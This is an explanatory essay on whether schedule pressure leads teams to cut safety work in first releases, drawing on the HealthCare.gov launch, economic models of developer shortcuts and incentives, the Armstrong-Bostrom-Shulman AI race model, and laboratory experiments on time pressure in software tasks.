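# Do Deadlines Strip Safety Work from the First Versions of Complex Systems?

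## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Teams release most complex systems, from websites to aircraft, on a date set in advance. Many engineers believe that when a team falls behind schedule, it cuts safety work before anything else, so the first version goes out without its safeguards. Researchers have examined parts of this view in software engineering, economics, drug regulation and accident investigation. Some writers on artificial intelligence rely on it when they predict that the first very capable AI systems will be unsafe.

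HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, is the kind of case people have in mind. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) opened it on October 1, 2013, and applicants began entering details of their jobs and wages. CMS had allowed only very limited independent security testing because programmers were still writing large parts of the software shortly before the launch, according to *Healthcare.Gov* (2014), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The agency's security chief told House Oversight Committee investigators that she had recommended refusing the site permission to operate, according to *CMS Officials Launched HealthCare.gov Against Warning of Agency’s Top Cybersecurity Official* (2013), a press release from the committee's Republican majority. Four days before the launch, the head of CMS signed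 a six-month interim authorization anyway, on condition that staff complete the testing afterwards. CMS did not test all the deployed parts of the main system until March 2014.

Insurance coverage had to begin by January 1, 2014, but no law required the website to launch in October. Drawing on 86 interviews and thousands of documents, the health department's inspector general found that some staff and contractors had mistaken the launch date for a legal deadline (HHS OIG, 2017).

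### Terms

Safety work is work done to prevent harm rather than to add function. It includes hazard analysis, security design, tests for dangerous failures and independent review, but not a test of whether a button opens the right page.

Schedule pressure is the gap between the time a task needs and the time people have for it, as those people perceive it. Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019), in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, reviewed 102 papers and found that some researchers define pressure by this perception and others by how far a project's schedule falls short of a normal one. A typical measure of the shortfall is

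pressure = (estimated time − time agreed with the customer) / estimated time.

A project estimated to take twelve months but given nine gets a score of 0.25. This score is unreliable if the estimate is wrong. If the planners should have said eighteen months, the score is still 0.25, but the team has only half the time it needs. Kuutila and colleagues conclude that wrong estimates are the usual source of time pressure. People can also overestimate the pressure, as did the HealthCare.gov staff who thought the law bound them to October 1.

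The first version of a system is its first release to people who depend on it, including colleagues at the company that built it. A shortcut is a hidden reduction in quality made to meet a date. The interim authorization at CMS only partly fits that definition. The head of the agency signed it openly, but HHS OIG found that technical staff had been reluctant to tell their superiors about the state of security testing.

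Technical debt is design or code that a team chose for speed and that makes later work slower, riskier or more expensive. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a report on software for managing investments. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," he wrote (Cunningham, 1992). He defended the practice, arguing that a little debt speeds development if the team soon repays it by rewriting the code. The danger, he argued, is in leaving the debt unpaid, because every minute spent on code that is not quite right counts as interest. Later writers widened the term. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, applies it to code of any age and traces much of the debt to tension between good practice and other demands, such as shipping.

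Missing safety work resembles debt in that the harm comes later, but the harm may fall on someone else. Programmers who write clumsy code usually have to deal with the problems it causes, but when an attacker steals applicants' wage records, the applicants bear much of the loss. Economists call this an externality, the part of a harm that falls on people other than those who decided to risk it.

### Four claims in one

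The common view combines four claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others. Suppose a team has 1,000 hours to build a product and would spend 200 of them on safety work. An earlier deadline then leaves the team 800 hours.

The weakest claim is that deadlines reduce safety work. It holds if the 200 hours shrink at all and the team completes fewer checks as a result. It would count against the claim if teams on comparable projects completed the same reviews and tests with and without deadline pressure. Kuutila and colleagues point out that people who are short of time may concentrate better and stop polishing details that nobody needs. A team under pressure could therefore save time by cutting unnecessary work and still complete all its safety work.

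A stronger claim is that deadlines reduce safety work by a larger share than other work. If a project planned 200 hours of safety work and 800 hours of other work, cuts to 80 and 720 hours would support the claim, because safety work would lose three fifths and other work a tenth. Cuts to 160 and 640 hours would refute it, because both would lose a fifth. Heavier losses among features would also refute it. HealthCare.gov is poor support for the claim because nearly everything suffered along with security testing. In the last weeks CMS postponed the Spanish-language site, the site for small businesses and a tool for browsing plans, and it never completed a full test of whether the parts worked together. Six people chose a plan on the first day.

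Another claim is that the effect is strongest in first versions. Testing this requires comparing the share of safety work lost to a tight deadline in a first release with the share lost under the same pressure in an update. If updates lose as large a share, the claim fails. Counting flaws is not an adequate test, because a new system is likely to have more of them than an old one whatever its schedule.

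Finally, the claim is useful only if the effect is regular enough to predict. Someone who knows only that a team is under pressure should be able to forecast the state of its safety work better than someone who does not know it. An average can hide projects that went opposite ways, and wide scatter would make such forecasts less reliable. In *Racing Against the Clock*, Edbert, Codabux and Verdecchia (2025) found this kind of scatter in technical debt. In some of their eight open-source projects, debt clearly rose as releases approached, and in others it stayed roughly level. The same date also had unequal effects within HealthCare.gov. Testers of the data hub, which carried applicants' information between agencies, examined its operating systems and network hardware, while testers of the main system did not examine theirs. The hub had a full three-year authorization by September 6.

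### Why safety work might be especially exposed

Much safety work comes late in a project. Frederick Brooks wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), which draws on his experience managing large software projects, that testing is usually the most badly scheduled part of programming. His rule of thumb gave a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to coding and half to testing. A twelve-month project would therefore have six months for testing, but if planning and coding take nine months and the delivery date stays fixed, only three remain. Delay at this stage is also the hardest to foresee because, as Brooks observed, nobody notices the trouble until almost the delivery date.

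However, lateness alone cannot explain why deadlines would cut safety work more than other work. It puts ordinary tests at as much risk as tests for dangerous failures, and it does not affect hazard analysis or security design done at the start.

One possible reason is that the success of safety work is invisible. Some researchers who study organizations with unusually few accidents define safety as a "dynamic non-event": people work constantly, and the result is that nothing happens. *HRO and RE* (Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues, 2019) debates the merits of that phrase at length. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from a car company engineer's description of the career consequences. That paper studies maintenance and process improvement, whose success is also invisible. The effects of skipping safety work can be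 just as hard to see. CMS reported 316 security incidents at HealthCare.gov and its supporting systems between October 2013 and March 2015. GAO (2016) found no evidence in any of them that an outside attacker had compromised sensitive data, so a manager who judged by that record alone would have had little reason to regret the launch.

The other candidate is that a product can be shown to executives without its safety work. In the weeks before the launch, the main contractor gave two successful live demonstrations of the insurance application while security testing was well behind schedule. The demonstrations required a finished application form but not finished security tests.

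### Other reasons for missing safety work

A missing safeguard does not by itself show that a deadline was to blame. Nobody may have known of the threat, the team may have lacked the skill to protect against it, or no customer may have asked for protection, so nobody budgeted for it. To distinguish schedule pressure from these explanations, we can ask what would happen if the deadline moved. Three extra months help engineers who know what to do but lack the time, but do little for those who have never heard of the attack.

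The first two explanations fail for HealthCare.gov, because the security chief had warned of the risk and federal rules called for the tests. Lack of skill and poor organization are harder to dismiss. HHS OIG named the absence of clear leadership as the most critical failing, and CMS staff and contractors later said that few people at the agency had experience integrating a project that large. GAO said an important reason for the security weaknesses was that the organizations involved had no shared understanding of how security worked in the main system. Its auditors, who began in December 2013, still found weak password controls and unpatched software. Pressure to open on October 1 cannot fully explain faults that remained months after that date, although CMS was still building more parts of the system during that time.

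Lateness and poor safety may also have a common cause. An organization that misjudges its schedule may misjudge its risks as well. Its projects would then be late and unsafe even if the lateness did no damage, and anyone who compared them with well-run projects would blame the deadline for problems that bad management caused.

### The claim about AI

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Part of this is value specification, which means stating or teaching the goals and limits the system should follow. The argument about AI starts from the claim that human values are complicated, so specifying them takes time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, has argued that an aligned system would take substantially longer to build than an unaligned one. According to the argument, developers competing to be first will not take that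 extra time, so early advanced AI will be poorly aligned. The extra time, money or lost capability is the alignment cost, often called the alignment tax. The pressure in this argument comes from rivals and has no fixed date, unlike in most cases researchers have studied. Alignment is also only partly safety work, because a system that misreads what its users want is a worse product. Customers may therefore demand some alignment, and the argument applies best to whatever part they do not notice.

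### What each kind of study can show

Accident investigators can trace a cancelled test back to a deadline, using documents and sworn testimony that no other researcher obtains. But they study only cases that ended badly, which is called selection on the outcome, so their work cannot show how often the same conditions ended well. One study that Kuutila and colleagues reviewed found that the delivery date had affected the development process in 93% of failed software projects. This figure links delivery dates to failure only if the percentage was lower among successful projects. Kuutila and colleagues excluded papers that brought in time pressure only afterwards, to explain an unexpected result.

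In a laboratory experiment, the researcher creates the pressure by shortening the time limit, setting harder tasks or rewarding speed. Random assignment then rules out ignorance and lack of skill as rival explanations, because both should be equally common in the two groups. These experiments are less realistic, though, because the tasks are short, the participants are often students, and nobody gets hurt if they are careless.

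Surveys can reveal shortcuts that nobody recorded, and developers who answer them often name deadlines as the main cause of technical debt. But these developers are judging their own work, and it is more comfortable to blame a tight schedule than to say they didn't know better.

Project records avoid that problem, but measures drawn from them can miss cancelled safety work. Edbert and colleagues analyzed 12,300 code changes and 371 releases with a program that estimates how many minutes it would take to repair the flaws in a piece of code. That estimate would not reflect a hazard analysis that the team cancelled. Some of the release dates may also have put little pressure on developers. Jenkins, one of the eight projects, publishes a release every Tuesday, so a change that is not ready can presumably wait a week.

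In a natural experiment, a rule or circumstance, rather than the researcher, exposes some cases to pressure and spares comparable ones. Because the stakes are real and the comparison is fair, natural experiments provide the best available evidence on cause outside the laboratory. But suitable rules are scarce and tend to govern a particular task, such as the review of a new drug, so it takes judgment to decide whether the results apply to engineers building a new product.

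The only direct way to test whether first versions are worse is to compare them with later versions. Security records make this comparison possible, but people find more flaws when more of them examine the software, and a successful product attracts more examiners as it ages.

Another test is whether safety work recovers when managers relax the deadline. For HealthCare.gov's second enrollment period, CMS put quality ahead of meeting dates, tested extensively and held back features that were not ready. But it had also brought in new leaders and outside engineers, restructured its main contract and reorganized how staff and contractors worked together, so the recovery cannot be credited to the schedule alone.

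Researchers can build theoretical models without data. They make assumptions about what managers know and stand to gain, then work out when managers benefit from cutting safety work and who bears the loss. The conclusions are only as reliable as the assumptions, but the models can yield predictions about which projects will cut safety work.

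## Economic and management models of cutting safety to meet a date

A tight schedule affects safety work only when somebody decides to skip a test or hide a fault rather than ask for more time. Economists and management researchers have modelled that decision at several levels, from a single programmer with a late task to companies racing each other to a new technology. Most of the people in these models act sensibly, given what they know and what they stand to lose, so a useful question is which facts would have to change for them to act differently.

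### A developer with an impossible deadline

Developers at a manufacturing company had to install software in a new plant by a fixed date. When they ran late, they took a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, but only after their part in it had become less obvious. They met the deadline, but a few months later the software failed and shut the plant down, which cost more than a late installation would have. Robert Austin of Harvard Business School gives this example in *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), a press release from INFORMS, the society that published his research.

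Austin (2001), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, modelled why developers who care about quality might do this. Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, set out the model in full. Two developers report to the same manager. Each has a task, and there is a probability p that good work will take longer than the deadline allows. Neither knows whether the other's deadline is impossible. A developer with a feasible deadline simply does good work, while one with an impossible deadline must either ask for more time or take a shortcut, which the manager cannot detect. The choices carry these penalties:

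- A developer who asks for time while the other appears to be on schedule pays C, the damage to a career from looking bad by comparison. If both ask, neither looks worse and neither pays.
- If one developer takes a shortcut, both pay Q1, because bad software hurts the reputation of everyone at the company.
- If both take shortcuts, both pay Q2.

C is larger than Q2, and Q2 is larger than Q1.

Call the developers Anna and Ben, and suppose Anna has an impossible deadline. She expects Ben to ask for time if his deadline is impossible too. If she asks, she looks bad only when Ben's deadline turns out to be feasible, so her expected penalty is (1 − p)C. If she takes a shortcut, she pays Q1 for certain. She therefore asks for time when (1 − p)C is no more than Q1, which means when

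p ≥ 1 − Q1/C.

Now suppose she expects Ben to take a shortcut whenever he is short of time. Ben will then always appear to be on schedule. If she asks, she loses C for certain, plus Q1 if Ben takes a shortcut, or C + pQ1 on average. If she takes a shortcut, her average loss is pQ2 + (1 − p)Q1, which can't exceed Q2 and is therefore always less than C, so she takes the shortcut whatever the value of p.

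In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. If Anna and Ben both take shortcuts, that is an equilibrium at every p, but if they both ask for more time, that is an equilibrium only above the threshold. In their experiments, Basten and colleagues set Q1 at 2, Q2 at 3 and C at 4, which puts the threshold at 0.5. If a fifth of deadlines are impossible and Ben is willing to ask for time, asking costs Anna 3.2 on average and a shortcut costs her 2. If nine tenths are impossible, asking costs her only 0.4 on average, because Ben is probably late as well.

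This is why adding some slack to a schedule can increase shortcuts. Below the threshold, every impossible deadline produces a shortcut, so the share of tasks with shortcuts equals p. A manager who adds enough slack to cut p from 0.4 to 0.2 halves the number of shortcuts. But a manager who cuts p from 0.6 to 0.4 may raise the share from zero to 40%, because lateness is now unusual enough to be embarrassing, while impossible deadlines are still common. Below the threshold, the developers can also face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off if they asked for time, but each gains by taking a shortcut. At p = 0.45, for example, a developer with an impossible deadline expects to lose 2.2 if both are willing to ask and 2.45 if both take shortcuts, but only 2 if she takes a shortcut while the other remains willing to ask.

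Austin concluded that managers can eliminate shortcuts by setting aggressive deadlines for individual developers. According to INFORMS, he advised managers to add time to developers' estimates when planning the project and to subtract time when setting individual deadlines, which few developers would regularly meet. The customer's delivery date would then leave time to extend those deadlines. A company that promised customers the aggressive dates would have no time for extensions.

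The result also depends on developers trusting each other. Austin assumes that above the threshold they settle on the equilibrium that is better for both, although they could still both take shortcuts. At p = 0.9, if Anna asks for time and Ben takes shortcuts, she expects to lose 5.8 instead of 2.9. Basten and colleagues show that developers who dislike risk may need a higher threshold, and the threshold in their laboratory test was higher than the theory implied.

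The result would reverse if managers punished everyone who was late, even when the whole team was late. Asking for more time would then always incur the penalty C, and developers would always prefer the shortcut. More impossible deadlines would mean more shortcuts, all the way up to p = 1. If managers attached no penalty to asking, nobody would take a shortcut at any p. Shape of Code's *A prisoner’s dilemma when agreeing to a management schedule* (2019) points out that developers might then ask for more time whether or not they needed it. It also questions whether the model has any practical use, since nobody has reasonable estimates of the penalties.

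Aggressive deadlines are especially bad for safety work. Q1 is the harm that developers themselves feel, which may be very small when an accident hurts strangers years later. If Q1 were 0.2 and C were still 4, the threshold would be 0.95, so managers would have to make nearly every deadline impossible before any developer asked for more time.

### Work that managers cannot measure

In Austin's game, developers can cut any work their manager can't see, not just safety work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why the work a manager can't see might suffer most. It considers a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Up to a point the worker doesn't mind working, so on a fixed salary they will put in a certain amount of effort and divide it as the employer asks.

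Suppose an engineer on a fixed salary spends 32 hours a week on features and eight on hazard analysis. The employer then offers a bonus for finishing features on time. An extra hour now earns more pay only if it goes to features. If the engineer finds both kinds of work equally tiring and has no other reason to prefer one, even a small bonus will move all the hours to features. If the product is worthless without the hazard analysis, the employer does best to offer no bonus.

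Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of home renovation contracts, which rarely reward builders for finishing on time, even though renovations often run late and disrupt the owners' lives. Such rewards are common in commercial construction. They suggest this is because commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so a builder can't easily speed up by doing worse work. A homeowner who can't judge the builder's attention to detail would be unwise to pay for speed. They acknowledge another possible explanation, that homeowners change their plans so often that the agreed date would lose its force.

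They also derive a formula for less extreme cases. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, it reduces to

best bonus = V1 − V2 × (k12/k22).

V1 and V2 are the values to the employer of a little more measured and unmeasured work. k12 is how much harder one task becomes when the worker does more of the other, and k22 is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes harder as the worker does more of it. If V1 and V2 are both 10 and k12/k22 is one half, the best bonus is 5 per unit. If V2 is 30 instead, the best bonus is −5, so the employer would want to discourage the measured task. If the worker dislikes risk, errors in measurement bring the best bonus closer to zero.

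When k12 is positive, the tasks compete for the worker's attention, and when it is negative, doing one makes the other easier. With both values at 10 and a ratio of minus one half, the best bonus rises to 15. Some safety work may make other work easier in this way. For example, an automated test that catches a dangerous failure may also help a programmer find ordinary bugs sooner, in which case a reward for speed could encourage testing. A hazard analysis that only produces a document is more likely to compete with features.

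This reasoning supports the claim that deadlines cut safety work by a larger share than other work, but only for safety work that is hard to measure. A safety test that appears on the manager's progress chart should survive, and hard-to-measure work that has little to do with safety, such as writing clear documentation, may be cut. An employer who understands the problem and values safety would not offer the harmful bonus, so a company that does offer it has either misjudged its effect or left someone else to bear most of the harm.

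If a company still needs strong incentives for speed, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and those that are hard to measure to another. The first worker can then earn a bonus for delivery, while the second, such as a safety reviewer, receives a fixed salary and has no financial reason to hurry.

### Shortcuts whose cost comes later

A manager can also cut important work without realizing the harm it will do. Repenning and Sterman call the result the capability trap, and base their account on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. An organization's output depends on how many hours people spend producing and on its capability, meaning how much they can produce in an hour. Maintenance, training and improvement take up hours now but raise capability or keep it from declining.

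A hypothetical team works 40 hours a week, 32 on production and eight on upkeep, and makes ten units per production hour, or 320 a week. If it abandons upkeep and spends all its time on production, output immediately rises to 400. If capability then falls by 5% a month, output is still about 326 after four months, but after five it is below 310, less than the team made before. By then the team is behind on its targets and has even less time to resume upkeep, so capability falls further.

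The trap is hard to escape because managers draw the wrong lesson from the early gain. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a manager who wants six more productive hours a week from each worker and believes the workers are lazy. Under pressure, the workers find two hours by taking fewer breaks and the other four by cutting training and improvement. The manager sees all six hours but not the cuts, and so overestimates the slack by a factor of three. When output falls months later, the manager concludes that the workers have become lazy again and applies more pressure.

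Managers don't learn about problems partly because workers hide them. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hid known defects, hoping that someone else's would be discovered first. The engineers feared looking worse than their colleagues, which is the career penalty in Austin's game. At another company, the rule was never to reveal a problem before having a solution.

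The chemical company DuPont found signs of the trap in its plants in 1991. It was spending 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to plant value, than the leading companies in its industry, but its equipment ran 10–15% less of the time. Mechanics were so busy repairing breakdowns that they had little time to prevent them. DuPont developed a game in which staff ran a simulated plant and learned that planned maintenance made results worse before it made them better. At plants that adopted the program by the end of 1993, maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, but they rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. The program may not explain the whole difference, because the managers who adopted it may have been better to begin with.

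A British Petroleum refinery in Lima, Ohio, had a similar experience. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months of its program. Later the average time between pump failures increased from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents and lost hours fell by a factor of four. One team, whose members had known for eight years how to stop the refinery from burning off butane, did so in two weeks for $5,000, which saved $1.5 million a year.

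The capability trap model does not clearly support the claim that first versions suffer most. Skipping documentation to finish a first release creates technical debt, so later releases could be under more pressure than the first, with less capability to meet it. The trap also requires a delay between the shortcut and its harm that is long enough to hide the cause. If skipping a safety test slowed the team the next morning, managers would soon stop allowing it. And if the product had no later versions and the team broke up after the launch, the project's managers might never face the consequences of the shortcut. Repenning and Sterman (2003), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors*, developed the formal version of the model from one firm's attempt to improve two processes. *The Capability Trap*, a later conference paper, extends the idea to the fatal collapse of a highway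 bridge in Minneapolis. Years of neglected maintenance on a bridge may go unnoticed until it fails.

### Releasing early and repairing later

Managers who understand all of this may still release an unsafe first version because being early is profitable. Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, explains in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) why this is common in software. Many programs become more valuable as more people use them. The first copy is expensive to make, but later copies cost almost nothing. Customers who have learned one program also find it costly to switch. These conditions tend to leave one company with most of the market, so a few months' lead can be worth more than a secure product. Anderson quotes the resulting attitude, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and calls it perfectly rational in many such markets.

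An extra month wouldn't necessarily make these products secure. A company launching an operating system needs other firms to write programs for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson argues that such companies therefore have a reason to leave security out even when they have time to include it. A company that delays its product to make it secure may also find that nobody will pay extra for a difference they can't see. Anderson compares software to a market with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. If buyers can't tell them apart, they will pay the average of $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

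This account predicts weaker safeguards in first versions, since that is when companies compete for customers. The prediction fails if customers can switch easily, because a later and safer product could then win them over. It is also uncertain whether safeguards improve by version 3, when the company has more time and money but may have less reason to please customers who can no longer easily leave.

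Patches make early release even more attractive. A carmaker has to repair a fault in each car, but a software company can write one patch and copy it for almost nothing. A patch that costs $1 million to write works out to $100 per customer if there are 10,000 customers, but only ten cents if there are ten million. Arora, Caulkins and Telang modeled this difference in *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006). In their model, a software company gains more from releasing a buggier product early and patching it later when its market is larger. Market size made no difference to the quality of physical goods.

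They also concluded that a software company with no competitors releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. One reason this can happen is that customers benefit from having the product sooner, but the company collects only part of that benefit in the price. According to an earlier version of the paper, from 2003, when two companies compete, the one that offers customers more value enters the market sooner than a monopolist would, with more bugs and more investment in patches. A buggy first version therefore doesn't prove that competition has harmed customers.

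Whether early release is good for society depends on who bears the harm and how much of it a patch can prevent. Suppose that delaying a product for a month would cost its maker $10 million and reduce the chance of a $1 billion accident from 5% to 3%. The expected loss falls by 2% of $1 billion, or $20 million, so the delay is worth its cost to society. But if the company would bear only 30% of the loss from an accident, it saves $6 million by spending $10 million, and it ships. It breaks even when it bears 50% of the loss. In general, it gains from waiting only if

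share of loss it bears × share of loss a patch cannot prevent × $20 million > $10 million.

| | Expected loss avoided by waiting | Saving to a company that bears 30% | Share of loss at which the company breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches prevent none of the loss | $20 million | $6 million | 50% |
| Patches prevent half the loss | $10 million | $3 million | 100% |

If patches prevented three quarters of the loss, waiting would save society only $5 million, and even a company that bore the entire loss would be right to ship. The ability to patch later justifies early release only to the extent that the harm is repairable. A patch can fix a web page that crashes, but it can't get back wage records that a thief has copied or undo an injury. A company that bears 30% of the loss ships in both of the cases in the table, so its decision to ship is not evidence that the harm is repairable.

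A patch also has to arrive before the flaw causes harm. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, studied companies whose products shared the same flaw and found that competition influenced how long they took to patch it. Even a company that patches quickly may not find a flaw before an attacker does. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds about 10,000, so the chance that these include the attacker's bug is about 1%. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but his assumptions imply a tenth of each.) The defender's odds improve if one patch can remove a whole class of bugs.

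Other changes to the release example would also reverse its conclusion. If a month's delay cost customers $15 million on top of the company's $10 million, society would lose more from the delay than it gained in safety. A second month of delay may not be worthwhile even if the first is. If it reduced the risk only from 3% to 2.5%, it would save $5 million and cost $10 million. And if the team spent the extra month adding features, the risk might not fall at all.

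Some evidence suggests that a company's decisions depend partly on how much of a loss it would bear. Anderson cites a survey of fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks suffered much less fraud and spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. Countries differ in many other ways, but the pattern is consistent with banks taking more care over losses they had to pay for themselves. A company's assets also limit how much of a loss it can bear. A company with $200 million in assets can pay at most a fifth of a $1 billion loss, whatever share the law assigns to it.

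### Races with no fixed date

In a race, how much a team loses by waiting depends on what its rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which the winner stands to gain a great deal. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than cutting precautions does.

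A team that succeeds gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. When one team succeeds, each of the others gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, while at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Take the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If all teams choose safety s and one of them lowers it by a tiny amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains dse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its system is now more dangerous if it does, which costs it d/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal, so

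s = μ/(en), and the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, the teams choose full safety and the risk is zero. Otherwise, adding teams or increasing enmity raises the risk, and making ability more important lowers it.

Knowing more about capabilities changes the teams' choices. When each team knows only its own, weak teams take the most risk, because they have little chance of winning safely. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and it chooses its level of safety according to its lead over the second. A narrow lead means few precautions. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for these cases give the following risks of disaster when e = 1:

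| Importance of ability (μ) | Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| 8 | 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 12.0% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 1.6% | 26.5% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, which Armstrong and colleagues regard as its most surprising result. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but the table shows a slightly lower risk with five teams than with two when μ is 8 and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. Publishing everyone's capabilities can be safer than keeping them private if both enmity and the importance of ability are low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67% with public information and 78% when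 each team knows only its own capability.

This race is harder to correct than the release decision above. The company ships because other people bear most of the loss, and it would wait if it had to bear enough of the loss itself. In the race, a disaster already leaves the winner with nothing, but the teams still cut safety because losing to a rival is also bad. With zero enmity, every team would choose full safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing technology or merging their projects.

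The teams in this model choose their precautions once and cannot repair the system afterwards, so the model best fits a technology whose first failure is catastrophic. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every precaution slows a team down. A precaution that also made the system work better would not put a team behind, so even bitter rivals would have a reason to adopt it. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein have modelled a similar trade-off between speed and quality in scientific races.

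## Laboratory experiments on software work under time pressure

Economic models can explain why a sensible developer might cut corners, but they can't show that people actually do so when short of time. Researchers have tested this by giving volunteers, usually students, small software tasks to do under time pressure.

Kuutila and colleagues screened 5,414 sources and reviewed 102 papers, 12 of which were experiments. They compared measured results from experiments with those from studies based on company records. Nine papers reported lower quality under time pressure, and three reported higher quality. Seven reported that pressure increased efficiency, two that it did so only up to a point, and two that it reduced efficiency.

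The evidence on quality is more mixed than those totals suggest. All three papers that reported higher quality are also among the nine, because each contained more than one result. Kuutila and colleagues counted results by direction, so some of the nine include differences that could easily be due to chance. They also warn that researchers who find no effect may have more trouble publishing.

They suspect quality falls simply because people spend less time on the work. If so, a hurried safety review gets worse for the same reason as any other hurried task, and time pressure does no special damage to safety.

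Haste harms some tasks more than others. In one experiment in the review, students given less time to write database queries did not work faster and got fewer queries right, apparently because they had no good way to speed up. In another, researchers tracked the eyes of students choosing software to buy. Those in a hurry concentrated on general topics and spent less effort on details than the others did.

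### Faster reviews and tests

In *Time Pressure* (2014), Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues studied two tasks that can prevent dangerous failures: finding defects in a specification and designing tests for the finished system. Fifty-four students at Aalto University in Finland did both tasks for a cash machine in one session and for an online shop in a second. In this crossover design, one group worked under time pressure in the first session and the other in the second. Some students missed a session, so there were 97 results to compare.

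The experiment put students in the hurried group under time pressure by multiplying their marks by a number that fell by 0.02 a minute, from 1.8 at five minutes to 0.2 at 85 minutes. A student who stopped after 45 minutes kept all the marks, while one who stopped after 65 kept 60%. Working the extra 20 minutes therefore raised a student's final mark only if it increased the mark before multiplication by more than two thirds.

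| Average result | Under pressure | Without pressure | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 4.32 | 4.77 | −0.194 |
| Test score | 23.61 | 23.50 | 0.020 |
| Defects found per hour | 5.90 | 4.32 | 0.650 |
| Test score per hour | 32.51 | 22.74 | 1.279 |

The effect size d compares the difference between two groups with the variation among individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The efficiency gains were therefore medium for reviewing and large for test design, and both were statistically significant.

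The losses in quality were not statistically significant, but the data do not rule out a real loss. Hurried students found 9% fewer defects, and the 95% confidence interval for that effect runs from −0.593 to 0.204, which includes both a medium-sized loss and a small gain. Students who spent longer on the work tended to find more defects, but those who felt more hurried did not find fewer. Mäntylä and colleagues concluded that any loss came from having less time, not from the strain of working under pressure.

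Efficiency is a poor measure of safety, because users are exposed to the defects that remain. Suppose a specification contains ten dangerous flaws. A reviewer who finds five in half an hour is more efficient than one who finds eight in an hour, but leaves five flaws instead of two. A manager could make up for this by using more reviewers. In an earlier experiment on manual testing, Mäntylä and a colleague estimated that several hurried testers could find 71% more defects than unhurried ones for the same total effort, though the two groups worked in unequal settings. A team that has simply run out of time doesn't have those extra testers.

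Mäntylä and colleagues also counted all defects equally and did not measure severity, so they could not tell whether hurried students missed more of the serious ones. One flaw in the cash machine's specification might be a missing rule for when the machine runs out of money, while another might be a harmless inconsistency.

Experience may protect people from the effects of time pressure. Students who had worked in the software industry found an average of 4.8 defects under pressure and 4.2 without it, while the others found 4.1 under pressure and 5.1 without it. This difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance, but earlier studies of accountants, golfers and chess players had found similar patterns. If the difference is real, experiments on students exaggerate the harm that deadlines do to professionals' work. Mäntylä and colleagues still advise against hurrying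 complex work that has to be right, such as programming an encryption algorithm.

### Shortcuts under impossible deadlines

Those students could work faster but had little reason to hide bad work. Basten and colleagues tested whether people would hide it, using Austin's model, in which developers stop taking shortcuts once impossible deadlines are common enough. They chose penalties for which the model predicted that shortcuts would stop once 50% of deadlines were impossible.

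In the first experiment, 48 students made choices for money without writing any software. Each round paid eight points, worth five cents each, minus any penalties. A student with an impossible deadline had to choose between reporting a delay and taking a shortcut. Afterwards the students learned whether their partner had delivered good work, but not whether the partner's deadline had been feasible. They played 24 rounds with one partner and 24 with another. In the second experiment, 124 students worked on small web page programming tasks, with the same partner for all 11 rounds.

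The table gives the shortcuts as a share of impossible deadlines and as a share of all tasks, calculated from the published counts.

| Deadlines meant to be impossible | Predicted shortcuts, all tasks | Choices only: impossible deadlines | Choices only: all tasks | Programming: impossible deadlines | Programming: all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 75% | 30% | 58% | 26% |
| 50% | 0% | – | – | 45% | 24% |
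| 60% | 0% | 42% | 25% | – | – |
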